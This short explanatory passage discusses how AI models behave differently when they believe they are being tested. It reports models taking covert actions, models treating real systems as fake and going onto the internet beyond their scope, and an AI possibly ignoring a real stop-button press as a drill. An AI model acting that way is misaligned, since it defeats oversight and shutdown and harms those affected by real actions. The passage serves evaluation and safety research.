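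In Apollo's experiments, models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test. In these incidents, by contrast, the belief that nothing was real made harmful behaviour seem acceptable. A model may therefore behave better in a test than in real use because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

More realistic tests can reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Anthropic points out that security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. A model that has met many convincing imitations has good reason to suspect that the next real system is also an imitation. Anthropic thinks that telling the models which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. Such an instruction works whether or not a model believes its surroundings are real.

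An AI that had been through hundreds of staged presses of its stop button could make the same mistake and assume a real press was another drill. Testers can check for this by telling the AI that a press is a drill and seeing whether it still stops.
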